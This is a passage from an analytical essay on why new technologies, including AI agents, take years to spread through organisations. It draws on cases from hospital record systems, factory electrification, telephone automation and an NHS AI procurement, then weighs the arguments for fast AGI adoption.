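England took a more centralised approach. In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT, which was supposed to give every National Health Service (NHS) patient an electronic record by 2010. Officials divided the country into regions and awarded each region's contract to one main supplier, so hospitals had little say in which system they got. In 2006 the National Audit Office estimated that the programme would cost £12.4 billion.

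Suppliers fell years behind or left, and in September 2011 the government announced it would dismantle the programme. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2013 that the expected cost was still £9.8 billion, because some contracts had to continue. The health department valued the benefits up to March 2012 at £3.7 billion, about half of what it had spent by then. The detailed hospital records failed, but the programme did deliver a national network and digital X-ray systems, which hospitals could use without changing how every ward kept its notes.

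NHS England announced in late 2023 that 90% of hospital trusts had an electronic patient record, thirteen years after the original deadline. The US Congress had also pushed hospitals with money and penalties, but it let each hospital choose its own product and paid only after the hospital had shown it was using the product. That difference may explain much of the gap between the two countries, although American hospitals also started with more money and had to bill for every patient.

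### A sepsis predictor that arrived too easily

Once a hospital has an EHR, the supplier can add new tools to it with little extra work. Hundreds of US hospitals turned on Epic's sepsis predictor, which ran inside their existing EHR and used data that staff already entered. It computed a risk score for each patient every few minutes and alerted staff when the score was high.

In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of patients with an alert had the condition. Epic had reported that the tool gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not between 76% and 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected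 by chance.

Because the model used antibiotic orders, it could look better in validation than it was on the ward. A validation that counts scores from after such an order gives the model credit for the doctor's own diagnosis. In 2024, another Michigan team counted only the scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis and found that the model did about as well as chance.

Hospitals installed Epic's model quickly and found out later that it did not work, so its weakness did not delay adoption. When Epic overhauled the model in 2022, it advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, which added a step to deployment.

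### AI note-taking

AI note-taking tools are also added to installed EHRs, and they have spread far faster than the EHRs did. The tool records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Hospitals don't have to move old records to a new system or change how other departments work, and one doctor can start using the tool while a colleague keeps typing notes. Doctors can also check a draft against a conversation they just had, whereas they can't check a sepsis score until they see whether the patient gets worse.

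According to Digital Health Insights' *AI can’t overcome healthcare’s data integration problems on its own* (2026), all 43 US health systems surveyed in autumn 2024 had adopted such a tool or were piloting one. That was less than two years after the current generation of language models made the tools practical. But the figure counts a system even if only a few of its doctors use the tool, and only 53% reported a high degree of success. Many blamed poor integration, and some doctors had to copy notes into the EHR by hand. The article relies heavily on a survey by MuleSoft, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells integration software, but the health systems also reported integration problems themselves.

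The Permanente Medical Group in California reported in 2025 that 7,260 of its doctors had used AI note-taking in about 2.5 million visits over 63 weeks. It estimated that this saved the doctors some 15,700 hours, which is only about 23 seconds per visit.

The best trial evidence also shows modest time savings. In a trial published in late 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI note-takers or to work as usual. Doctors with a tool called Nabla cut their time on each note by about 10% more than the control group did. Those with Microsoft's tool showed no significant saving. Doctors given either tool used it in only about a third of visits. Other benefits may be larger than the time saved. In a 2025 study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, the share reporting burnout fell from 52% to 39% after 30 days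 with an AI note-taker. But the study had no control group, and clinicians who volunteer for a new tool may be inclined to like it.

So once a hospital has installed one system, it can add the next one quickly, although any gains still depend on how staff use it in their daily work. In December 2026, Will reported that VA had decided, after a free trial of several months, to include Oracle's Clinical AI Agent, which drafts notes, in future deployments of the new EHR. Doctors can learn to use such a tool in days, but those whose hospitals still run VistA may have to wait until as late as 2031 for Oracle's version, unless VA gives them a different one that works with the old system.

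## How long electricity, computers and other automation took to spread

Councils and hospitals are public or heavily regulated, so their slowness with new software may be a poor guide to how fast technology spreads in general. Private manufacturers had stronger reasons to hurry, yet American factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

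The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison built his first central generating stations in 1881, and manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). But in 1899 motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories. The share reached about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

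In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory. The first owners to electrify their factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts, belts and machines where they were. In the 1890s some owners moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines. The last step was "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

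Factories saved little money by using electricity just to turn shafts. Devine reports that group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of the total. Unit drive brought much larger gains because machines no longer had to be lined up with shafts. Owners could arrange them in the order of the work, run cranes through space that belts had filled, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

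Engineers therefore understood the benefits two decades before most factories had them. David's main explanation, which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, is that replacing steam-age factories that still worked was unprofitable. The details also had to be worked out for each kind of factory, and it took time for enough architects and electrical engineers to learn how. Devine adds that toolmakers were still designing most of their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive.

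The gains showed up in national figures in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that for about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than its inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929, the difference was more than 5% a year. The improvement reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

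Reorganisation was only part of the cause. Electricity from public utilities became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices in the decade to the early 1920s, which led employers to change how they hired and kept workers. Part of the forty years was therefore spent waiting for cheap power, and some of the surge might have come without new layouts. Still, evidence from individual plants supports the view that electrification itself had an effect. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*, which covers North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

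Countries that began electrifying later did so faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a follower can adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Once somebody has shown how to use a technology, it may therefore spread faster than electricity did in America.

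### Computers and the productivity J-curve

David wrote about electricity to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, output per hour worked in the United States grew by 2.7% a year in the first 25 years after the Second World War, but by only 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994, as personal computers spread. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) describes a boom from 1995 to 2004, after which growth fell by about half, to roughly 1.5% a year in the 2010s.

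One explanation is that businesses owned fewer computers than Solow's remark implies. According to slides from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, computers made up about 5% of the value of business equipment in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. The share had been half that a decade earlier.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives another explanation, based on measurement. To use a new technology well, a firm has to redesign its processes and retrain its staff. This work has lasting value, but national accounts mostly do not count it as output. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are making this investment and too high when it pays off.

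In a made-up example, a firm turns 100 units of labour and equipment into 100 units of goods a year. For two years it puts a tenth of its effort into reorganisation and makes 90 units a year. Afterwards it makes 110 a year. The firm gave up 20 units of goods to create the new way of working, and it uses up a fifth of that investment, 4 units, each year.

| | Before | During each year of reorganisation | Afterwards |
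|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Uncounted output: better processes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Counted inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uncounted input: use of the better processes | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Productivity with everything counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

The official figures would show productivity falling by 10% and then jumping by 22%, which looks roughly like the letter J on a graph. With everything counted, productivity would stay level and then rise by 6%.

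The hidden investment in real economies is large. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for it, American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. The increase in that gap adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, but growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points after the boom. Although the comparison is rough because the two productivity measures differ, mismeasurement seems to explain little of the slowdown.

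Some of the early dip in productivity is a real loss. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that firms that adopted AI became less productive at first. They also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought robots and shed workers, which suggests that the change disrupted production. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average than other firms, but a firm deciding whether to adopt cannot know that it will be one of them.

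In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), McElheran, Yang and colleagues found that only 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021. Managers most often gave cost and the lack of a suitable use as reasons for not using it. Factories with recent digital systems, such as cloud computing, were more likely to adopt AI, but those with older on-site computer systems were not. The data predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so they cover an earlier kind of industrial AI.

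### Adoption lags across countries

Economists chose to study electric motors and computers partly because both were puzzling cases. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used a broader sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with large differences between technologies and between countries. A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

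These averages are easy to misuse in arguments about AI because they measure how long a technology took to reach each country, including late arrivals in poor countries, not how long a firm needs to start using it. A related model in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the date of arrival from the intensity of use. A country can have a technology for decades and still use little of it. In the WIPO study, developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies did.

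Newer technologies have spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found shorter lags for them, and Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Across all technologies, the gaps between countries closed by about 4% a year, so half of a gap took about 17 years to close. This trend is a reason to expect AI to reach every country sooner than electricity did, but a weaker reason to expect firms to reorganise sooner, because faster trade and communication can bring a product to a country without changing how people there work.

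### How AT&T replaced its telephone operators

The closest historical match to replacing workers with AI inside one large organisation is AT&T's replacement of its telephone operators with machines. The operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half its workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why replacing them took so long.

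Almon Strowger invented the automatic telephone switch in 1889. He offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's network, but got no reply, according to the Richmond Fed. AT&T tested its own automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it no cheaper or better than operators. In 1917 it began advising its local companies to automate in big cities, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T closed its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978.

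An automatic switch could connect a call, but operators had also timed calls, written billing tickets and helped callers who did not know the number. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, prices and buildings around operators. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so engineers had to put letters beside the digits on the dial. Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented it. AT&T also had to persuade sceptical local managers and get regulators to approve new prices.

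Feigenbaum and Gross describe this with a simple model of a central task that every other activity depends on. For each activity, automating either it or the central task saves α/2, and doing both the same way, by hand or by machine, saves a further β. If a firm automates only the central task, it gains α/2 on each activity but loses β, because the rest of the work is still manual. When β is greater than α/2, the change loses money even if the machines are free. Automating everything keeps β, but the firm has to pay for machines for every task.

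AT&T eventually developed a standard procedure for converting a town to automatic switching. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the change cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%, while the company hired more clerks, mechanics and managers. Even so, automating the remaining exchanges took almost sixty years, mainly because small towns had little to gain. Manual switching became unmanageable in large cities first, because a network of *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, or just over a billion for 45,000 subscribers. By 1940 AT&T and the independent telephone companies had automated at least part of the service in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, but in only 7% of those outside the top 500.

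AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and its regulators let it raise prices to cover new equipment. This gave it a reason to automate, though a competitor might have forced it to move faster. State-owned telephone services elsewhere were just as slow. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

The AT&T case only partly supports the premise that delays come mostly from organisations. For much of the first thirty years, adoption was slow because automatic switches were no better than operators, and organisational obstacles added to the delay. After 1940, the remaining conversions were slow mostly because of the economics of small exchanges. The switch did only one part of the operator's job, so an AI agent that could also handle billing and confused callers would avoid some of AT&T's problems.

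### Technologies that spread quickly

David's example and AT&T's are memorable because the delays were so long, but Feigenbaum and Gross also list technologies that spread fast. American farmers quickly adopted hybrid maize where it suited local conditions, and doctors quickly adopted vaccines and antibiotics in the mid-twentieth century. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite washing machines and dryers, which took over a task without disrupting other tasks. Their AI examples are fraud detection and product recommendations, which firms adopted relatively quickly.

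In all these cases, the user could replace the old thing with the new one without changing the surrounding work. Farmers planted different seed in the same fields, and doctors prescribed different drugs to the same patients. AI note-taking in hospitals belongs in this group, because one doctor can start using it alone. Retail barcode scanners do not, because they were of little use until shops had stock-control software and suppliers printed codes on their packaging.

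The amount of reorganisation a technology needs can depend on how it is used. Factories could use an electric motor to turn an old shaft with little reorganisation, but they gained little. Giving each machine its own motor, known as unit drive, brought a large gain but needed a new factory. AI could therefore spread quickly as a writing aid and slowly in uses that change how a firm runs. But a technology can have large effects without reorganisation, as antibiotics did when they saved many lives without changing how doctors worked.

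### Generative AI against the personal computer

Generative AI seems to have broken the historical pattern of slow adoption. Within two years, 40% of American adults had used it, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer (PC) after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The generative AI figure comes from surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Their working paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, concluded that workers had taken up generative AI as fast as the PC, and that adoption at work and home combined had been faster. In the published version, which gives higher figures for late 2024, adoption at work was also faster than for the PC.

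Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to measure hours of use rather than numbers of users, and they also objected that this comparison ignores the price of a PC. They thought generative AI might have spread much more slowly than the PC by other measures.

The surveys are compatible with early PCs having accounted for a larger share of working hours than generative AI. The working paper estimates that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all working hours, and that 23% of workers had used it for work in the previous week. In a 40-hour week, that comes to roughly two to nine hours for each of those users. The surveys give no equivalent figure for PCs. But if a fifth of workers had used a PC for half of each day three years after its launch, PCs would have accounted for 10% of working hours, at least twice the share for generative AI.

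Generative AI has reached people faster than the PC did, but it may not have taken over more of their work than the PC had at the same age. Its low price is partly an effect of earlier diffusion. ChatGPT could reach millions of people within months because they already owned computers and had internet connections, whereas factory owners around 1900 often had to generate their own electricity. Later AI systems will also have that advantage, so correcting for it entirely when forecasting them would be a mistake.

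### Which past technology resembles AI that can integrate itself?

A forecast by analogy depends on its reference class, the past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Comparing AI to factory motors and telephone switches suggests that it will take decades to spread, while comparing it to antibiotics and chatbots suggests a few years. The historical record does not settle which class a general AI agent belongs to.

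David and Wright themselves warned against using the history of electricity to predict the future of computers, because the path of a new technology depends on decisions that people have yet to make, and two productivity curves may match by coincidence. Later events support their warning. In *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2013), Syverson pointed out that the productivity slowdown of 2004 to 2012 resembled one during electrification that was followed by an acceleration. There was no such acceleration between 2012 and the pandemic.

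General AI agents pose a harder problem for the analogy because they might do the integration themselves. With electric motors and Strowger's switch, people had to design the factories and draw up the numbering plans, and part of the delay was the time they took to learn how. An agent that could map a firm's processes, convert its records and rewrite its software would supply the skill that David described as scarce.

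The nearest precedent may be the Detroit Edison Company, which did the integration for its customers. According to Devine, it announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation work for free. Utilities like Detroit Edison helped unit drive to spread, but they had less success with firms that already generated their own power, because few were willing to write off working equipment. Much of the growth in demand came from firms putting up new buildings.

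David and Wright argue that American factories gained more from electrification than British ones partly because American high schools were producing workers who could keep learning new routines. AI agents might make the workforce more adaptable in a similar way, though a company can copy an agent at once, whereas schools took decades to produce those workers.

If no past technology could integrate itself, the average lag of about 45 years is weak evidence about how fast one that can would spread. The lack of a precedent removes a reason to expect delay, but it does not make fast diffusion likely. A forecaster can still ask which of the old delays an AI agent that can integrate itself would remove. It would ease the shortage of people who know how to redesign a factory or an office. It would also make conversion cheaper, so some owners would replace old systems sooner. Regulators would still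 have to approve AT&T's prices, and a small telephone exchange would still have little to gain from converting. Detroit Edison's experience suggests that the remaining delay would fall mostly on established organisations whose old systems still work, while new firms could start with AI.

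## What makes integration slow

Premise 2 is that organisations, not weak technology, caused most of the delay in past projects. The best test is a project whose technology was ready before the organisation started, and England's NHS recently ran one.

In July 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to help 66 hospital trusts use AI to check chest scans for lung cancer and other problems. The trusts worked in regional networks, and each network chose a tool from suppliers that had already shown they met the rules on medical devices and data protection. Officials expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools in December. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied three networks in depth in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, and all three missed these dates by months.

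| Network | From launch to contract | From contract to first live use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 months | 6 months |
| B | 10 months | 2 months |
| C | 14 months | 4 months |

By June 2025, almost two years after the launch, 43 of the 66 trusts were using their tool. The suppliers had already built the AI, so nearly all of this time went into choosing it, buying it and fitting it into hospitals. In each of the three networks, most of the time passed before anyone signed a contract.

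### Nine sources of delay

Incompatible interfaces caused some of the NHS delay. The trusts kept their scans in systems from different suppliers, so engineers often had to connect the same AI tool separately at each trust. One network avoided this duplication because it had already moved its trusts onto standard systems. Another used the programme to standardise its trusts' systems, which delayed this AI tool but may make the next one easier to install.

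Factory data is often scattered or undigitised. Sarah Constantin, who worked at the software company Palantir in 2016 and 2017, describes manufacturers where each machine stores its own sensor readings and the team running one machine may be unable to see data from the others. Other records exist only on paper or as scans. She heard of a large aerospace manufacturer that kept its aircraft quality tests as scanned, handwritten forms, which made it very hard to look for trends. Before a company can analyse such records with AI or ordinary statistics, somebody has to collect and digitise them and put them into a common format.

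Even digital data can be hard to use without knowledge that nobody wrote down. In one of Constantin's examples, two columns of a table contain identical numbers. They may be copies of one sensor's output, in which case an analyst can safely delete one, or they may come from two sensors that agreed only because somebody had switched off the setting that makes them differ. The table doesn't show which, so the analyst has to ask someone who knows the machine.

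Getting permission to see the data can take longer than working on it. An engineer who spent eight years at Palantir recalls in *Reflections on Palantir* that some customers bought 8-to-12-week trials, and that the team spent almost all of that time getting access and the last week scrambling to have something to show. Some of this caution is reasonable. Chipmakers, for example, worry about industrial espionage. Constantin worked with one company that made suppliers spend over $1 million on a secure room for its data before it had agreed to buy anything.

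Some employees resist because they could lose power or their jobs. The Palantir engineer describes teams that existed mainly to control access to a data source, so sharing the data threatened the teams themselves. Constantin also met people who feared that a new tool would replace them or make their results look bad.

According to Constantin, Palantir devoted at least a third of its staff to working at customers' sites, where they set up the software, taught employees to use it and negotiated with reluctant data owners for access. It sold only to companies in serious trouble, whose executives had a strong reason to order departments to cooperate. Front-line workers who liked the software then put pressure on their managers. Both accounts are recollections from a single supplier with unusually troubled customers, so they are better evidence of how data owners cause delay than of how often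 they do.

Procurement held up the NHS programme partly because losing bidders objected. Every network heard from rejected suppliers. Some only wanted feedback, but others alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Some networks chose one trust to lead, but in others each trust had to complete its own contract.

Hospitals also had to redesign some of their work. In one network, the AI labelled scans as critical, high or standard priority, which changed the order in which radiologists read them. Testing took more time because a mistake could harm a patient. Staff tried the tools on old scans, then ran them in "shadow mode", a trial before going live. Testing also causes problems in other fields where errors are serious. GAO reported in 2020 that 10 of 15 major US defence IT programmes were between a month and five years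 behind schedule, and officials partly blamed testing delays for rising costs.

Liability and regulation limited what the NHS could gain from the tools. Senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable if a patient's disease went unnoticed, and their training did not address this. Staff also had to finish reading each scan themselves before looking at the AI's result. While that requirement lasts, a more accurate tool can help doctors see urgent scans sooner and catch things they missed, but they will still have to read every scan.

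### What people blame and what researchers measure

Managers and researchers have suggested many causes of delay. *Assessing the relationships among information technology project complexity, complication, and success* cites a 2006 list of 53 warning signs of IT failure, including weak management support and poor handling of requirements. Zowghi and Nurmuliani concluded from a survey that changing requirements contribute significantly to software projects running late and over budget.

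However, the causes people give depend on their own role. *Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error* (Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) compared three kinds of evidence from a Norwegian software company with about 100 employees: interviews with eight managers, written reports on 68 finished projects, and a statistical analysis of the same projects. Few project managers blamed poor planning or management. In the written reports, staff tended to attribute inaccurate estimates to things outside their control, such as unexpected events, and accurate ones to their own skill or foresight. Some developers suggested over lunch that clients' unrealistic hopes of a low price had pushed estimates down, but hardly anyone wrote that in a report.

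Statistics can reveal causes that people overlook. Earlier statistical studies had linked larger projects to larger errors in estimates, but the people researchers interviewed or surveyed did not mention size. The Norwegian company's projects showed no such link, perhaps because nearly all were small, with a median of 45 working hours. A statistical model using each project's characteristics accounted for only 11% of the variation in how inaccurate the estimates were.

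Larger public IT projects seem to have more problems. *Taxing the Taxpayers*, by Dwaipayan Roy, Anant Mishra and Kingshuk Sinha, covers 240 US federal technology programmes. Those with a wider scope changed their official plan for budget, schedule and scope more often. The link was weaker where agencies split the work into smaller units or had more competent programme managers, which fits the idea that faults spread between connected parts. *A reflection on why large public IT projects fail* (2020) identifies size and volatility as core features of such failures.

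Roy told Federal News Network that, according to GAO, more than half of federal technology programmes had changed their official plans at least once and more than a quarter at least twice. Each change requires a time-consuming approval, Roy said in *New Research Identifies Best Practices* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, which published the study. But the number of changes is only a rough measure of delay, because an agency may also revise its plan to add something useful.

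The most direct measurements of delay come from the move away from mainframes. Around 1990, large organisations began to switch from mainframes, which ran most programs on one central computer, to "client/server" systems, which shared the work between desktop computers and smaller central machines. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) followed 12,545 American workplaces that were using mainframes in 1989. By the end of 1994, about 60% had added some server capacity, but only 15% were known to have retired their last mainframe. The 15% figure is probably a little low, because about a fifth of the workplaces had dropped out of the data by then.

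The most complex organisations were the last to switch from mainframes. A popular theory in the trade press had predicted that they would switch first, because they were the most frustrated with their mainframes. Workplaces that used computers mainly for scientific calculation moved early, while banks, insurers and state and local governments were among the slowest, although they had the most to gain in the long run. Bresnahan and Greenstein blame the cost of "co-invention", their term for what users have to work out for themselves before a technology becomes useful, such as new procedures, job descriptions and programs.

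Bessen's *Technology Adoption Costs and Productivity Growth* (2003) estimates that the cost of adjusting to new equipment in US manufacturing rose from about 3% to about 7% of output between 1974 and 1983, and links the rise to investment in information technology.

Bresnahan and Greenstein also tested whether computer departments had blocked the change to protect their own position. They looked at the share of each workplace's important software that its own staff had written, since such software could give the department more power. Among workplaces with complex systems, those with a share about 25 percentage points higher typically waited 10% to 15% longer to buy their first server, but took no longer to retire their last mainframe. The researchers reasoned that if departments had succeeded in resisting the change, the retirement of mainframes should have been delayed too. They therefore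 weakly favour the simpler explanation that staff needed time to work out how to rewrite unusual programs.

Similarly, workplaces with ties to a mainframe supplier were slower to start, but there is little sign that they were slower to finish. Workplaces were slower to finish when they relied on third-party software that ran only on one maker's mainframes. Many of the companies that made this software were small and served niche markets, so rewriting their products for the new systems was not profitable. Office politics matters less in this evidence than in Constantin's account. The two are compatible because Palantir was an outsider asking for other people's data, whereas the computer departments were replacing systems they ran themselves.

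### Amdahl's law and a 36-month rollout

How much time better technology could save depends on how much of a project it affects. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, says that the parts of a process left alone limit the gain from speeding up the other parts. If a job takes time *T*, and a share *p* of it becomes *s* times faster, then:

new time = *T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

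In a hypothetical 36-month rollout, building the system and migrating data take 12 months, testing takes 8, procurement takes 6, and training and reorganisation take 10. Making the building and migration ten times faster would cut that stage from 12 months to 1.2, and the whole rollout from 36 months to 25.2.

| What becomes ten times faster | Building and data | Testing | Procurement | Training and reorganisation | Total |
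|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 36 months |
| Building and data | 1.2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 25.2 months |
| Building, data and testing | 1.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 10 | 18 months |

If building and testing took no time at all, the rollout would still take 16 months, only two fewer than with the tenfold improvement. Halving the time for procurement and training would cut the 18-month rollout by eight months. So as the technology improves, an organisation gains more from speeding up everything else.

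The example assumes each stage starts after the last one has finished. Real stages overlap, which can reduce the benefit of faster technology. If training ran alongside building and testing, the original rollout would take 26 months. Making building and testing ten times faster would cut it to 16 months, a saving of 38% instead of 50%, because the rollout would then have to wait for training to finish.

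Amdahl's law also assumes that speeding up one stage doesn't change the length of the others. But a shorter building stage would give managers less time to change their minds about what they want, so there might be less work to redo. The time saved could then be greater than the formula predicts.

### Which delays better technology could shorten

The sources of delay fall into three groups, based on what would shorten the delay most. The table separates machines that cannot share their data from other data problems, because software alone cannot fix those machines.

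| What would help most | Sources of delay |
|---|---|
| Better technology | Incompatible interfaces; scattered or undigitised data; much of the testing |
| Trust or authority | Unwritten knowledge; permission and security review; redesign of work; staff who lose power or jobs |
| Changes in the law or new equipment | Public procurement rules; liability and regulation; machines that cannot share their data |

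Palantir's history suggests better tools can remove much of the technical work. Its engineers first connected and cleaned customers' data largely by hand, and colleagues then built software to automate the repetitive parts. According to *Reflections on Palantir*, the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 80% in 2023, compared with 32% at the consultancy Accenture. The engineer who wrote it owns Palantir shares, and margins also depend on prices, but the gap is large enough to suggest that software had replaced a lot of labour. Constantin, by contrast, considers the negotiation almost impossible to automate.

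Some delays fit partly into more than one group. Palantir eased customers' genuine security worries by building detailed access controls and audit trails into its software, so better technology can sometimes help earn trust. A computer can run thousands of test cases overnight, but a hospital that wants to see how a tool performs over a month of real patients has to wait a month. A private company can simplify its own purchasing rules, but a public body must follow procurement law.

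Physical equipment can be the slowest to change. If a machine cannot send out its data, the owner has to modify or replace it, and may not want to stop production to do so. The owner may sensibly wait until the old machine wears out, as with steam-age shafts and belts.

Premise 2 mostly holds for mature technology. In the NHS programme the AI already existed, and most of the hospitals still needed more than a year to start using it. The premise is weaker for new technology. AT&T's early switches were no better than operators, and the first client/server systems lacked good programming tools and were less reliable than mainframes. Adoption sped up as these problems eased.

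Technical work can also take up much of a project even when the technology is mature. Organisations created many of their interface and data problems by buying incompatible systems over the years, but solving those problems is still largely engineering work. In the invented rollout, if engineers did their part ten times faster, the total time would halve to 18 months. Most of that time would go to procurement, training and reorganisation, which depend much more on what people agree to do and what the law allows.

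## Whether general AI agents could avoid these delays

Companies routinely hire people without a three-year integration project. A new employee gets a laptop, passwords and a colleague to ask for help, then starts working with the software the company already has. If AI agents could join a company in the same way, much of the usual integration work would be unnecessary. Premise 3, that the old causes of delay will also apply to general AI agents, would then be mostly false.

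### The new-hire argument

In 2025 Steven Byrnes asked how highly skilled immigrants manage to join an economy so quickly. Dwarkesh Patel took up the question that December in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and added further reasons. Their combined argument has five steps:

1. Skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, and nobody has to redesign it for them.
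2. AGI will be able to do whatever those immigrants do.
3. AGI will also settle in faster than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb the skills that the firm's other AI workers have learned.
4. Employers often cannot tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. With AGI, they could start another copy of a model that had already proved itself.
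5. Firms hire people constantly in spite of these difficulties, so they will take on AGI even more readily.

Patel also thinks the slow uptake of AI in 2025 shows that the models lack some ability, and dismisses as "cope" the explanation that technology takes a long time to spread. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies' revenue was a tiny fraction of that. Patel argues that if the models could do what those workers do, firms would be willing to spend trillions on them.

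Patel thinks the most important missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next small task would need its own training. Human employees don't need a training programme for every such task, because they can learn from a few corrections.

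Slow uptake can't count as evidence for the new-hire argument, because Patel's conclusion already assumes the argument is right. Firms would make little use of AI whether it lacked ability or was slow to spread. A better test is to compare how quickly different organisations adopt the same product. Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in February 2026 for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that keen individual developers and young start-ups take up a product like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food-sales company does. Both get the same agent, so missing ability can't easily explain the whole gap, although the agent may work better on a start-up's small, recent programs than on a large firm's old ones.

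### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, had made a similar argument in June 2024. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, compares GPT-4, then a leading model, to a smart new hire who started five minutes ago and hasn't read any company documents or met the team. To become a "drop-in remote worker", it needed to be given the background that a new hire picks up in the first month, to work on one project for weeks, and to use a computer as people do, including for email and video calls. Aschenbrenner expected all this by about the end of 2027.

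The essay also predicts a "sonic boom" in AI's economic effects. Firms have to change their workflows and build infrastructure to get much out of weaker AI, and that may take longer than developing the drop-in worker. Suppose a firm needs three years to integrate today's AI, and after two years a drop-in worker comes on the market that takes three months to integrate. The firm would have the better AI working nine months before it finished installing the worse one. Integration friction would then make the economic change more sudden, because it would delay the weaker systems without much slowing the stronger one. A firm that expected this might sensibly put off the three-year project, so slow uptake of one generation of AI is weak evidence about how quickly firms will adopt the next.

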